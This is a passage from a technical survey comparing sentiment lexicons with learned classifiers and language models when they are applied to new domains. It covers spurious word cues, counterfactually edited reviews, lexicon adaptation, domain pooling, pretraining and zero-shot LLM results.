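Here L is the lexicon's score, and c stands for signals that the lexicon misses but that hold in both domains. The patterns peculiar to the target and source domains are t and s, and e is the error from having limited training data. Let C, T, S and E be the average squares of c, t, s and e over the target texts, and assume that the four are uncorrelated. The mean squared errors are then

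lexicon: C + T

learned classifier: S + T + E.

The lexicon does better when the shared signals it misses (C) matter less than accidental patterns in the source domain (S) and estimation error (E) combined, or C < S + E. With unlimited training data, E is zero and the condition becomes C < S. This matches Lin and colleagues' condition that less than half of what the flexible model adds carries over to the new domain.

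More text from the same source domain reduces E but not S, so it may never be enough to beat the lexicon. Averaging over K source domains with unrelated accidents reduces S to S / K. Labelled text from the target domain helps even more, because the classifier can then learn t as well, leaving only the error E. The table shows invented values with C = 4 and S = T = 6, so the lexicon's error is 10 in every row.

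| Training data | Learned classifier's error | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| One other domain, few texts (E = 3) | 6 + 6 + 3 = 15 | Lexicon |
| One other domain, unlimited texts (E = 0) | 6 + 6 + 0 = 12 | Lexicon |
| Six other domains, unlimited texts (E = 0) | 1 + 6 + 0 = 7 | Learned classifier |
| Target domain, few texts (E = 3) | 3 | Learned classifier |

Six domains help this much only if their accidental cues are unrelated. Six kinds of film review would all teach the classifier that "2" is a bad sign. If the target were also film reviews, this cue would be useful and would count towards C. Aue and Gamon's classifiers likewise transferred best between similar domains.

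The model makes two simplifications. It measures squared error in a score, while a sentiment classifier only has to get the sign right, and Lin and colleagues warn that classification needs a separate analysis. It also assumes the lexicon contains no accidental patterns, although SO-CAL's developers took many of its words from reviews. A learned classifier can pick up false patterns even if it is linear, as Lin and colleagues point out. The classifier that gave "2" a harmful weight in the kettle example was linear.

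Ben-David and colleagues also estimate how much labelled target text makes text from other domains unnecessary. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features and a total divergence of 0.715 between the domains, their theory gives a threshold of about 1,601 / 0.715², or 3,130 texts. Beyond that, adding even unlimited source text should make the classifier worse. This figure is only a rough guide because the bound is loose, but their experiments confirmed that distant source data stop helping once there is enough target data.

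Nobody has to choose between weights that are completely fixed and weights that are completely learned. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, fit weights w by minimising

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w − w₀‖²,

where X holds the features, y the correct answers and w₀ a set of starting weights. In a sentiment classifier, w₀ could be the values in a lexicon. A very large θ would keep those values, θ = 0 would ignore them, and with any θ in between, labelled texts would gradually override them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tried the method on 20 small datasets unrelated to sentiment, taking w₀ from simple rules such as giving every feature equal weight. With only 50 training examples, it worked well at every value of θ, whereas the usual practice of pulling weights towards zero did worse when θ was large.

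## Which words mislead each kind of system

In theory, a learned classifier loses accuracy in a new domain partly because it relies on patterns that hold only in its training domain. To look for such patterns, Brooke listed the 100 words with the most positive weights and the 100 with the most negative weights in an SVM that had reached 85.1% accuracy on 2,000 film reviews.

### What an SVM learned from film reviews

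Taboada and colleagues report that many of the words were predictable. "Worst", "waste", "unfortunately" and "mess" counted against a film, while "memorable", "wonderful", "laughs" and "enjoyed" counted in its favour. Other words express no opinion but still counted. "Writer", "director", "plot", "script", "2", "video", "tv" and "series" were negative, while "performances" and "ending" were positive. Function words also had large weights, with "as", "yet", "with" and "both" strongly positive and "since", "have", "though" and "those" negative. People's names were also prominent.

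These weights help on film reviews because they reflect real patterns there. Like sequels, films based on video games or TV series tend to get worse reviews. "Flaws" had a positive weight, perhaps because reviewers mostly mention flaws when they are about to forgive them. A lexicon that lists "flaws" as negative would misclassify those reviews.

In a new domain, such weights can mislead a classifier, as the weight on "2" did with the kettle review. "Video" is common in camera reviews, where it names a feature, so its negative weight wrongly lowers the score of "The video is sharp." Function words occur in nearly every text, so their weights affect nearly every score, whether or not the patterns behind them hold in the new domain.

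SO-CAL's separate dictionaries avoid one of these errors, because "plot" is negative only as a verb, as in plotting a murder.

Sharma and Bhattacharyya (2013), in *Detecting Domain Dedicated Polar Words*, give a rough idea of how common accidental cues are. They searched 2,000 film reviews, half of them positive, for adjectives that lean towards one class. A neutral adjective should occur equally often in both classes, so its expected count E in each is half its total. If it occurs P times in positive reviews and N times in negative ones, the test statistic is

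χ² = [(P − E)² + (N − E)²] / E.

An adjective with 28 positive and 12 negative occurrences has an expected count (E) of 20 in each class and a χ² of 6.4, above the usual significance threshold of 3.84.

At a very low threshold of 1.07, 932 adjectives passed the test, but human annotators judged only 51% of them to be real sentiment words. Removing plot descriptions and raising the threshold to 3.84 increased this to 61%. The test probably lets through too many adjectives because it counts every occurrence separately, and one review can repeat the same adjective many times. Some adjectives were also parts of film titles, such as *The 13th Warrior*.

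### Reviews rewritten to reverse their sentiment

A list of odd weights doesn't prove that the weights cause errors. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tested this by paying people to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make only necessary changes. This produced 2,440 pairs of original and edited reviews, 1,707 of them for training.

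Edited reviews are hard for a classifier that relies on accidental cues. Suppose a worker changes "A dull horror film with a weak script" to "A gripping horror film with a strong script". A linear classifier has weights of −0.8 for "dull", −0.4 for "weak", +0.5 for "gripping", +0.3 for "strong", −0.6 for "horror" and −0.3 for "script". It correctly gives the original a negative score, −2.1. It also gives the edited version a negative score, 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is wrong. The error occurs because the unchanged words "horror" and "script" outweigh the two new ones.

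Training on both the original and edited reviews removes the problem. Suppose "horror" occurs in 60 negative and 30 positive originals. If the workers never delete it, it also occurs in 60 positive and 30 negative edited reviews, for a total of 90 in each class. Naive Bayes then gives it a weight of log(90/90) = 0.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for an SVM and for BERT.

| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, edited | BERT, originals | BERT, edited |
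|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,414 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The SVM trained on originals did no better than guessing on edited reviews, even though these were still reviews of the same films. Increasing the training set to 19,000 originals hardly helped, as the SVM then scored 87.8% on originals but only 60.9% on edited reviews. Adding the 1,707 edited reviews raised its score on edited reviews to 76.2% and left its score on originals unchanged. BERT's accuracy dropped far less on edited reviews, perhaps because it had been pretrained on more varied text.

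The linear models' accidental cues included "romantic", "life" and "both" on the positive side and "horror", "minutes" and "script" on the negative side. "Both" and "script" had the same polarity on Brooke's lists, which came from a different collection of reviews, so some of these cues are regular features of film reviews. They would help a classifier on a new dataset of film reviews and mislead it only in other domains.

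Kaushik and colleagues then tested the models on Amazon reviews from six categories, on tweets and on Yelp reviews. In each cell below, the first figure is the accuracy after training on 3,414 original reviews, and the second is after training on the same number of reviews, half of them edited. The LSTM is a recurrent neural network without pretraining, and the ELMo model uses pretrained word representations.

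| Model | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| LSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Training with the edited reviews improved accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons, with an average gain of 7 points across all 15. Naive Bayes trained with them did better on Amazon and Yelp than BERT trained without them. This is the most direct evidence that learned classifiers lose accuracy in other domains because of their training data as well as the difficulty of the new text.

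It is less clear how much of the gain came from removing accidental cues. When workers made a negative review positive, the words they added most often included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". The edited reviews therefore also gave the models more examples of words that signal sentiment in any domain. Accuracy on the original film reviews fell by 1 to 2 points for the SVM and BERT, but rose for the other three models, by almost 4 points for naive Bayes. If the edits had only removed cues that work on films, accuracy should have fallen for all five.

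A word that a worker leaves alone when reversing a review's sentiment may still be relevant. Two people edited each review, and the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average, so there are many ways to reverse a review. The method is also expensive, at about five minutes and 65 cents per edit. In five minutes, somebody could probably label several reviews from the new domain.

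Later researchers have tried to produce the edits automatically. According to *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Wang and Culotta (2021) wrote a program that finds the words responsible for a review's sentiment and replaces them with their antonyms. *NeuroCounterfactuals* itself generates rewrites that change more than the minimum.

### Words that mislead a lexicon

A lexicon's errors come mostly from real sentiment words that mean something else in the new domain. "Unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon*, give the example of "crush", which is negative in Hu and Liu's lexicon but positive in a blender review that says "it does crush the ice!". "Cold" is likewise positive in a fridge review.

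Other words lose their sentiment in a new domain. The best-known case is finance, where Loughran and McDonald (2011) found that general lexicons performed very poorly and built a new one by hand. A company's accounts list its "liabilities" whether it is thriving or failing, so a lexicon that counts the word as negative adds noise. If most of the words it misreads are ones it counts as negative, the lexicon also makes companies in general look worse than they are.

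A general lexicon also lacks words that express sentiment in a particular domain. Sharma and Bhattacharyya found 274 words that have a polarity in film reviews but were missing from the general lexicon they used.

Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, measured how the sentiment of words varies between groups of people and over time. They built a separate lexicon for each of 250 Reddit communities, and others for 150 years of American English. "Soft" had a very different sentiment in a sports community than in one about toy animals. "Terrific" was strongly negative in the nineteenth century and is now close to "good".

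Over the 150 years, more than 5% of sentiment words switched polarity completely. If the switches were spread evenly, a lexicon of 5,000 words would have about 17 words with the wrong polarity after a decade, which is too few to matter much. The true rate could be higher, because this count leaves out words that became neutral, or lower, because some apparent switches may be errors by the program that estimated the polarities. Either way, differences between communities are probably a bigger problem for a modern lexicon than its age.

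Context can mislead a lexicon too. In *Cross-Domain Contextualization of Sentiment Lexicons*, Gindl, Weichselbraun and Scharl (2010) used labelled reviews to train a system that changes a word's polarity according to the other words in the review. From Amazon reviews, the system learned to treat "cartridges" and "customer" as signs that "service" was a complaint, so it misread a printer review that praised the "great customer service". Gindl and colleagues then compared 2,500 Amazon reviews with 1,800 from TripAdvisor and removed the context words that caused errors in either collection. This significantly improved results across domains without worsening them within a domain. Removing domain-specific cues can therefore help a lexicon as well as a learned classifier, although finding them here required labelled reviews from both domains.

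### Comparing the two kinds of system word by word

Mahajani, Srivastava and Smeaton (2023), in *A Comparison of Lexicon-Based and ML-Based Sentiment Analysis*, looked for individual words that make a lexicon disagree with a learned tool, Microsoft's commercial Azure service. The lexicon, the Hedonometer, has 10,222 common words that people rated from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). It scores a text by averaging the ratings of its words and has no rule for negation.

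Researchers ran the Hedonometer and Azure on about 150,000 English texts from financial news, general news, tweets and film reviews. For each domain, they fitted a linear regression that used the Hedonometer words in a text to predict the difference between its two scores. If a word had a very small p-value, its effect on the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, and its rating would have to change for the Hedonometer to agree with Azure.

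The ten words with the smallest p-values differed between domains. The list for financial news included "strong" and "profit", and the list for film reviews included "video", "dream" and "violent". Mahajani and colleagues conclude that a word's importance depends on the domain and that no word causes disagreement everywhere. They say only "mom" appears in more than one domain's list, but "great" and "video" do too.

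The conclusion is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. The regression for film reviews covered up to 2,673 words, and over 100 of them would have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. The list for financial news includes "jason", "matt" and "owl", which look like chance results. Lists drawn at random from hundreds of words would rarely overlap either, so the small overlap doesn't show that the words' real effects differ. The regression also uses Azure's scores as the target, so it can't show which of the two tools is wrong about a word.

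### Adapting a lexicon from unlabelled text

Unlabelled text from the target domain, which Eisenstein used to weight a lexicon's words, can also correct their polarity. Reviewers write "clean and tidy" far more often than "clean but messy". SentProp, the program that Hamilton and colleagues used for their Reddit and historical lexicons, uses such patterns as follows:

1. Collect unlabelled text from the target domain, ideally tens of millions of words.
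2. Represent each word as a list of 300 numbers, calculated from how often other words occur within four words of it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.
3. Link each word to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between more similar words.
4. Choose about ten positive and ten negative seed words by hand. For finance, they include "profit" and "gains" on one side and "litigation" and "volatile" on the other.
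5. Start a random walk at the positive seeds, moving from word to word along the links and sometimes jumping back to a seed. Record how often the walk visits each word, then do the same from the negative seeds.
6. Divide each word's positive score by the sum of its two scores.

In step 5, the program repeatedly updates the list p of all the words' scores:

p(t+1) = β · T · p(t) + (1 − β) · s.

T contains the strengths of the links, s gives equal weight to each seed and zero to every other word, and β sets how far the walk moves from the seeds. If "quiet" ends with a positive score of 0.006 and a negative score of 0.002, its polarity is 0.006 / 0.008 = 0.75, on the positive side. The program repeats this 50 times with random subsets of the seeds. A word's polarity is unreliable if it changes a lot between runs.

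Hamilton and colleagues checked the result for finance against Loughran and McDonald's hand-built lexicon. Their method ranked a random positive word above a random negative one 91.6% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the next best method. So a method given about twenty seed words and a collection of company reports can recover most of the labels that experts assigned by hand.

The method that Wang and colleagues propose starts from an existing lexicon and looks for words whose polarity has changed. It links words that reviewers join with "and", "but" and similar words. An "and" might mean an 80% chance that both words have the same polarity. Suppose that the lexicon gives "cold" only a 30% chance of being positive, but fridge reviews join it by "and" to three words that are each 90% likely to be positive. Each link then favours a positive reading by 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 to 0.26.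 Multiplying these together gives

0.3 × 0.74³ : 0.7 × 0.26³ = 0.122 : 0.012,

so "cold" is now about 91% likely to be positive. A single link would raise it only to 55%. The method relies on most words keeping their usual polarity, because a word can be corrected only by neighbours that are right.

### What adaptation gains

A better word list is useful only if it improves text classification. Mudinas, Zhang and Levene (2018), in *Bootstrap Domain-Specific Sentiment Classifiers from Unlabeled Corpora*, tested whether it does, using a symbolic system called pSenti. Like SentProp, their method represents words as lists of numbers, but it replaces the random walk with a simple linear classifier trained on the seed words. This classifier recovered the finance lexicon slightly better than SentProp did.

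Mudinas and colleagues found that adaptation can introduce the same kind of error that Brooke found in the SVM. If many customers complain about a product's weight, the program may give "weight" a strongly negative value, which would be wrong for other products or even for the next model of the same product. They therefore considered only the 7,866 words in two general lexicons. This keeps out words like "weight", but it also stops the program from adding new sentiment words from the domain.

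The table shows F1 scores out of 100. The third row is for an LSTM trained on the labels that the adapted system assigned to the unlabelled reviews.

| System | Film reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| pSenti, general lexicon | 70.5 | 74.7 |
| pSenti, adapted lexicon | 76.8 | 77.1 |
| LSTM trained on the adapted system's labels | 81.0 | 77.6 |
| LSTM trained on one eighth of the real labels | 74.6 | 73.5 |
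| LSTM trained on all the real labels | 91.2 | 80.2 |

Adapting the lexicon added 6 points on film reviews and 2 on Amazon reviews. The adapted system beat an LSTM trained on about 3,000 labelled film reviews or 1,000 labelled Amazon reviews. An LSTM trained on all 25,000 labelled film reviews beat the adapted system by 14 points.

*Lex2Sent* (Lange, Rieger and Jentsch, 2022) uses unlabelled text without changing the lexicon's values. It represents each text, and the lexicon's positive and negative halves, as lists of numbers, then labels a text positive if it is closer to the positive half. To reduce the effect of chance, it averages 36 versions trained on randomly reshuffled texts. It scored 80.0% on film reviews and 76.8% on Amazon reviews, compared with 73.3% and 69.3% for the best of six ordinary lexicons.

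On tweets about airlines, Lange and colleagues' program scored 72.4% and the best lexicon 68.3%, but about 76% of these tweets are negative, so always guessing "negative" would have scored higher than either. When they set each method's cut-off so that it labelled the correct share of tweets negative, VADER scored 82.1% and their program 79.1%. VADER's main problem with these tweets was therefore its cut-off, which a better word list would not have fixed.

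### Whether an adapted lexicon is still symbolic

An adapted lexicon still uses a word list and hand-written rules, and a person can read and correct the list. Nobody fitted its values to texts with sentiment labels, so it isn't a learned classifier in the usual sense. Taboada and colleagues take a similar view of some classifiers by Read and Carroll, which they call "in effect, dictionary-based" because only the way of building the dictionary differs. But the LSTM trained on a lexicon's labels has thousands of weights that nobody can read as a dictionary.

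Lexicons are attractive for new domains because they don't depend on any one domain, but an adapted lexicon loses this advantage. Its values come from a particular collection of texts, so it can do worse on other kinds. On Amazon kitchen reviews, Mudinas and colleagues measured an F1 of 76.1 for a lexicon adapted to kitchen reviews, 74.9 for one adapted to electronics, 73.6 for one adapted to videos and 74.5 for the general lexicon. Adapting to electronics or videos instead of kitchen reviews therefore lowered F1 by 1.2 and 2.5 points respectively, and the lexicon adapted to videos did worse than the general one.

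## Learned models with broader training: many domains, pretraining and large language models

Most of the learned classifiers that did worse than a lexicon in a new domain were trained on one narrow collection, such as survey comments, film-review sentences or Jira messages. Broader training can include unlabelled text from the target domain, labelled text from several other domains, or pretraining on a huge and varied collection.

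### Pivot words between product categories

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, adapted classifiers between Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Their method, structural correspondence learning (SCL), links the vocabularies of two domains through pivots, which are words that are common in both domains and signal sentiment in the source domain. Ziser and Reichart (2016), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, describe how it works:

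1. Choose as pivots up to 1,000 n-grams that are frequent in the unlabelled reviews of both domains and that best predict the labels in the source domain.
2. For each pivot, train a linear classifier to predict from a review's other n-grams whether the pivot occurs in it. Nobody has to label anything for this, because a review either contains the pivot or doesn't.
3. Put the weights of all these classifiers into one matrix and reduce it to its 50 to 150 main directions, using singular value decomposition.
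4. Calculate where each review lies along these directions and add the results to its n-gram features.
5. Train the sentiment classifier on the labelled source reviews and apply it to the target domain.

If the source domain were films and the target were kettles, "excellent" would be a good pivot. Film reviewers who write "excellent" also tend to write "gripping", and kettle reviewers who write it tend to write "never leaked". Suppose both expressions have a value of +0.5 along one of the directions. After training on the labelled film reviews, the classifier gives this direction a positive weight of 1.2. "Never leaked" then adds 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 to a kettle review's score, although no film reviewer used the phrase. The method doesn't remove the harmful weight on "2", because the classifier still uses the original n-grams as features.

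The pivots that Ziser and Reichart list include "excellent", "works well", "boring" and "disappointed", and most of them could come from a sentiment lexicon. In effect, the program compiles a small general lexicon and uses it to infer the polarity of words specific to the new domain, much as SentProp does with its seed words.

Blitzer and colleagues reported that SCL removed 46% of the error due to changing domain, on average, compared with a classifier without adaptation. When Ziser and Reichart ran SCL again on all 12 pairs of source and target, it helped much less. They also tested a neural version, in which one small network predicts all the pivots at once. Its output weights are fixed word embeddings of the pivots. "Great" and "excellent" have similar embeddings, so the network learns to represent reviews that suit either word in much the same way. These are the average accuracies in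 per cent:

| Transfer | No adaptation | SCL | Neural version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between books and DVDs | 74.8 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| Between electronics and kitchen | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.3 |
| Between these two groups | 70.4 | 71.9 | 76.3 |
| All 12 pairs | 73.1 | 74.3 | 78.1 |

Mansour and colleagues measured an in-domain accuracy of 83.1% on the same four product categories. If that figure also holds here, the unadapted classifiers lost about 10 points, of which SCL recovered about 1 and the neural version 5. SCL may have done worse than in 2007 partly because most of the unlabelled reviews in the release that Ziser and Reichart used are positive, while Blitzer and colleagues had equal numbers of positive and negative ones. Ziser and Reichart also tested on 2,000 reviews per category instead of 400, so their figures are more precise. They chose all settings on source-domain reviews, which avoids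 the upward bias in Aue and Gamon's best-of-24 results.

Adaptation helped more when the domains were further apart. On 7,086 sentences from blogs, classifiers each trained on one product category averaged 65.2% without adaptation and 76.9% with the neural version. The one trained on kitchen reviews improved from 61.6% to 84.1%.

Ziser and Reichart didn't test a lexicon, but the symbolic system pSenti allows a rough comparison. On Amazon reviews, it had an F1 of 74.7 with a general lexicon and 77.1 after Mudinas and colleagues adapted it with unlabelled text. These are about the levels the learned classifiers reached before and after adaptation, so unlabelled text from the target domain doesn't clearly favour either kind of system.

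### Training on four domains and testing on a fifth

Pooling labelled text from several domains requires no data from the target domain, but the results depend on what is in the pool, as they did for Aue and Gamon. Rizgelytė (2026), in a master's thesis at Vilnius University, trained older kinds of classifier on film reviews from two websites, Amazon reviews, Spotify app reviews and tweets. Combining the training sets had mixed and mostly small effects. Even transfer between the two film-review sites was weaker than their shared topic would suggest.

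In *Modular Domain Adaptation*, Chen, Card and Jurafsky (2022) directly compared pooled training with lexicons. They used five English collections: tweets about airlines, general tweets, Amazon book reviews, long film reviews from IMDb, and single sentences from film reviews. They trained a logistic regression on four collections and tested it on the fifth, holding out each collection in turn. Its features were the 5,000 most frequent words in the training texts. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

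| System | Untuned | Tuned to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Liu's lexicon | 68.0 | 70.6 |
| LIWC, a commercial lexicon | 64.8 | 68.9 |
| General Inquirer | 63.5 | 67.5 |
| VADER | 63.1 | – |
| SentiWordNet | 60.8 | 68.0 |
| Logistic regression | 64.7 | 71.2 |

In this table, the best lexicon leads by 3.3 points in the untuned results, and logistic regression leads by 0.6 points in the tuned ones.

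The tuning uses 250 labelled texts from the target domain, but it doesn't refit the value of any word. For a lexicon, the labels only determine the best cut-off between positive and negative. For logistic regression, they give an estimate of the class balance, and unlabelled target texts show how common each word is. The score of a text is then

log [P(positive) / P(negative)] + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ),

where xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the text and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is its weight, and mᵢ is the share of target texts that contain it. The class balance and the terms wᵢmᵢ are the same for every text in the domain. So here too, all that changes in the target domain is the cut-off.

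The correction has more effect during training, where Chen and colleagues applied it to each source domain separately. About three quarters of the airline tweets are negative. A classifier trained on them together with collections that are more positive could give "flight" a negative weight just because the word identifies an airline tweet. Accounting for each domain's class balance separately makes this less likely.

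The 0.6-point lead after tuning is too small to show which method is better. The gain from tuning the logistic regression had a standard deviation of about 4 points across the five domains, so another set of domains could easily reverse the order. The 71.2% is also somewhat doubtful, because an appendix gives the same figure for a version that used the exact class balance of the target domain instead of an estimate from 250 texts. On a separate set of test texts, using the estimate lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 70.0%. If the 71.2% did come from the exact class balance, that could account for the whole lead.

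The lexicons' lead before tuning is also uncertain, because it belongs to only one of the five. They averaged 64.0%, slightly less than the logistic regression. Someone without labelled text has no sure way of knowing that Hu and Liu's lexicon is the one to choose. (VADER has no tuned score because Chen and colleagues treated it as a finished classifier, although its cut-off can be moved, as Lange and colleagues did.)

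Most of the learned classifier's improvement over earlier experiments came from the variety of its training texts. When Chen and colleagues trained the logistic regression on one collection at a time, it averaged 57.4% on the others, lower than any of the lexicons. That is 7 points below the pooled result, a large difference even though they calculated the two averages slightly differently. Knowing the exact class balance raised the single-domain figure to 67.0%, so much of the loss came from a badly placed cut-off.

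Gradient reversal, a more elaborate attempt to remove the influence of domains, trains a model to predict sentiment while making its internal representation useless for predicting which domain a text came from. It lowered average accuracy by about 1 point for logistic regression and about 10 points for RoBERTa. Information about the domain can evidently help a model judge sentiment even in a domain it hasn't seen.

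Chen and colleagues also suggest a way to use the same labels for tuning and for checking the result. The user divides the labelled texts in half, estimates the class balance on one half, measures accuracy on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two accuracies. With 250 texts, the standard error of the accuracy is about 3 percentage points, so the user can detect a serious failure but can't choose between a lexicon at 70.6% and a classifier at 71.2%.

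### What pretraining changed

RoBERTa did much better than either. After training on the same four collections, it averaged 80.3% on the fifth, 12 points more than the best untuned lexicon. Using the exact class balance raised this to 81.9%. On the separate test texts, RoBERTa scored 78.9% without tuning and 83.1% after further training on 250 target texts. It also had a smaller transfer drop than logistic regression, as including the target domain in the training data improved RoBERTa by 5 points and logistic regression by 11.

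However, pretraining did not make up for narrow training data. RoBERTa trained on just one of the five collections averaged 62.2% on the others, lower than four of the five lexicons. With the exact class balance it reached 69.9%, still slightly below Hu and Liu's lexicon with a tuned cut-off. This is the clearest case in which a lexicon can match a pretrained network, and it is realistic because many published classifiers are pretrained networks further trained on a single dataset.

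The result depends heavily on which domains a test includes. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) also trained models on one collection at a time, but transferred them only between similar kinds of review. One of their tests used short sentences by professional film critics and full-length IMDb reviews by ordinary viewers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with each model's two results on the same test set side by side.

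| Model | Full reviews, trained on full reviews | Full reviews, trained on sentences | Sentences, trained on sentences | Sentences, trained on full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.9 | 73.9 | 80.6 | 78.3 |
| LSTM | 89.9 | 78.0 | 87.5 | 63.7 |
| BERT (base) | 91.8 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 | 92.8 | 95.6 | 91.0 |

The mean transfer drop was 7 points for the bag-of-words model, 18 for the LSTM, 4 for BERT and 3 for RoBERTa. The LSTM result in the table is for word2vec embeddings. With GloVe embeddings, the LSTM's drop was about 8 points.

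The critics' sentences come from the corpus used to train the Stanford network, so this test repeats the shift from sentences to long reviews in the 2017 comparison. There, the network scored 63.8% on long film reviews and the syntactic rules scored 74.1%. RoBERTa, trained on the same corpus of sentences, scored 92.8% on long reviews from a different collection. Even the bag-of-words model scored 73.9%, about the same as the rules. The 2017 result is therefore better evidence about the Stanford network, and about adding up its sentence labels, than about learned classifiers that can read a whole review.

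Smaller changes of domain had little effect. Hendrycks and colleagues divided Yelp restaurant reviews into American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese food, then trained models on one cuisine and tested them on the others. Performance fell by an average of 2.5 points for bag of words and 0.9 for RoBERTa. When predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, BERT transferred well between men's, women's and baby clothing but poorly from baby clothing to music.

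It isn't clear why pretraining helps so much. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because the GloVe embeddings were trained on about 840 billion words and word fragments, and BERT on about 3 billion. Model size doesn't explain it either, since the large version of BERT lost about as much as the base version. RoBERTa, which was trained on more varied text than BERT, lost less. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this variety may account for part of the gain, along with the pretraining method, in which the model learns from text without human labels.

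Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a classifier's confidence can reveal that a text is foreign to it. A lexicon gives some warning, because it finds few or none of its words in such a text. They gave classifiers trained on film sentences other kinds of text, including newsgroup posts and image captions, and set a confidence threshold that caught 95% of them. At that threshold, the bag-of-words model wrongly flagged 88% of ordinary film sentences, RoBERTa 43% and the large version of BERT 31%. The older classifiers were often more confident about foreign texts than about film sentences. BERT's warning is better than none, but it can't replace a labelled sample.

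The largest comparison from this period is *More than a Feeling* (Hartmann, Heitmann and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 272 datasets with 12 million labelled texts. Pretrained models with further training were, on average, over 20 percentage points more accurate than established lexicons. The paper also reports that these models can do worse than popular benchmarks suggest, and that accuracy depends strongly on the number of classes and the length of the texts.

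The 20-point lead is an average over many datasets and doesn't measure how performance changes when a model is used outside its training domain, so Chen and colleagues' smaller experiment is better evidence on transfer. Its 12-point gap suggests that a pretrained model with varied training keeps more than half of that lead in a domain it hasn't seen, although the two studies used different datasets and lexicons.

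### Large language models without labelled examples

A large language model can classify sentiment without further training. In zero-shot classification, the user writes a prompt that contains the text and names the classes, and the model replies with a class. Few-shot classification adds a few labelled examples to the prompt. Like a lexicon, a model used this way has no transfer drop, so the relevant measures are again the level and spread of its scores.

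*ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (2025) cites two early tests, both from 2023, with conflicting results. Kheiri and Karimi found that GPT models did much better than earlier systems on social media posts, while Kocoń and colleagues found that ChatGPT did worse than RoBERTa, especially at detecting emotions and nuances that depend on context.

The difficulty of the task explains some of the disagreement. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), a survey, reports that in a test on 26 datasets, language models did well enough at simple classification but lagged behind smaller models with task-specific training on harder tasks. For predicting one to five stars on Yelp reviews, the language model scored 52.4% and the smaller model 65.6%, according to *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (2025). The smaller model's training data showed how Yelp users assign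 stars. A zero-shot prompt contains no such information, and neither does a lexicon, which is why Imran and colleagues' syntactic rules also did badly at predicting stars.

Lexicons have done much worse than language models in tests that report scores for both. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025) used two sets of posts from online health communities, with positive, neutral and negative classes. On both datasets, GPT-4.1 classified 83% of posts correctly with a zero-shot prompt and 86% with a few examples. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with downloadable weights, was the most accurate. The lexicon VADER had F1 scores of 72, 57 and 25 for the three classes, and recall of 75%, 61% and 20%. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the three recalls, so VADER's was at most 75%, which is at least 8 points below GPT-4.1's, and the true difference was probably larger.

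*Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* cites a test in 12 languages where the gap was also wide. GPT-4's ratings correlated with human annotators' ratings at 0.59 to 0.77, compared with only 0.20 to 0.30 for dictionary methods. Squaring these correlations shows that GPT-4 accounted for 35% to 59% of the variation in the human ratings, and the dictionaries for 4% to 9%.

Other recent studies have each tested both kinds of system on a single type of text. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026) compared VADER, a RoBERTa model trained on tweets, and several GPT and Claude models on surveys in which people picked words to describe a product and explained their choices. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) compared VADER and another lexicon-based tool, TextBlob, with three GPT models on Reddit comments. The GPT prompt asked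 for 0 (negative), 1 (neutral) or 2 (positive) and included the post that each comment replied to, while the lexicon tools received only the comment. A comment such as "Same here" is impossible to classify without the post, so part of any difference between the tools would come from this extra information. Still, the ability to use this context is an advantage of language models, since adding the post to VADER's input would mix the post's sentiment with the comment's.

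None of these studies compares how much the performance of a current language model and a lexicon varies across the same set of domains. The health, survey and Reddit studies each cover one type of text, and the models they test, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and o3, are far behind those of late 2026. There is good evidence that language models perform better than lexicons, and if anything it understates their advantage because the models tested are old. But there is no comparable evidence on whether their performance also varies less between domains.

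*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (November 2026) compared zero-shot systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with models trained on each dataset. The leading zero-shot systems had seen no labels from the target datasets, yet on average they scored between zero and about two points lower than the models trained in-domain. Few classifiers in the older transfer experiments came as close.

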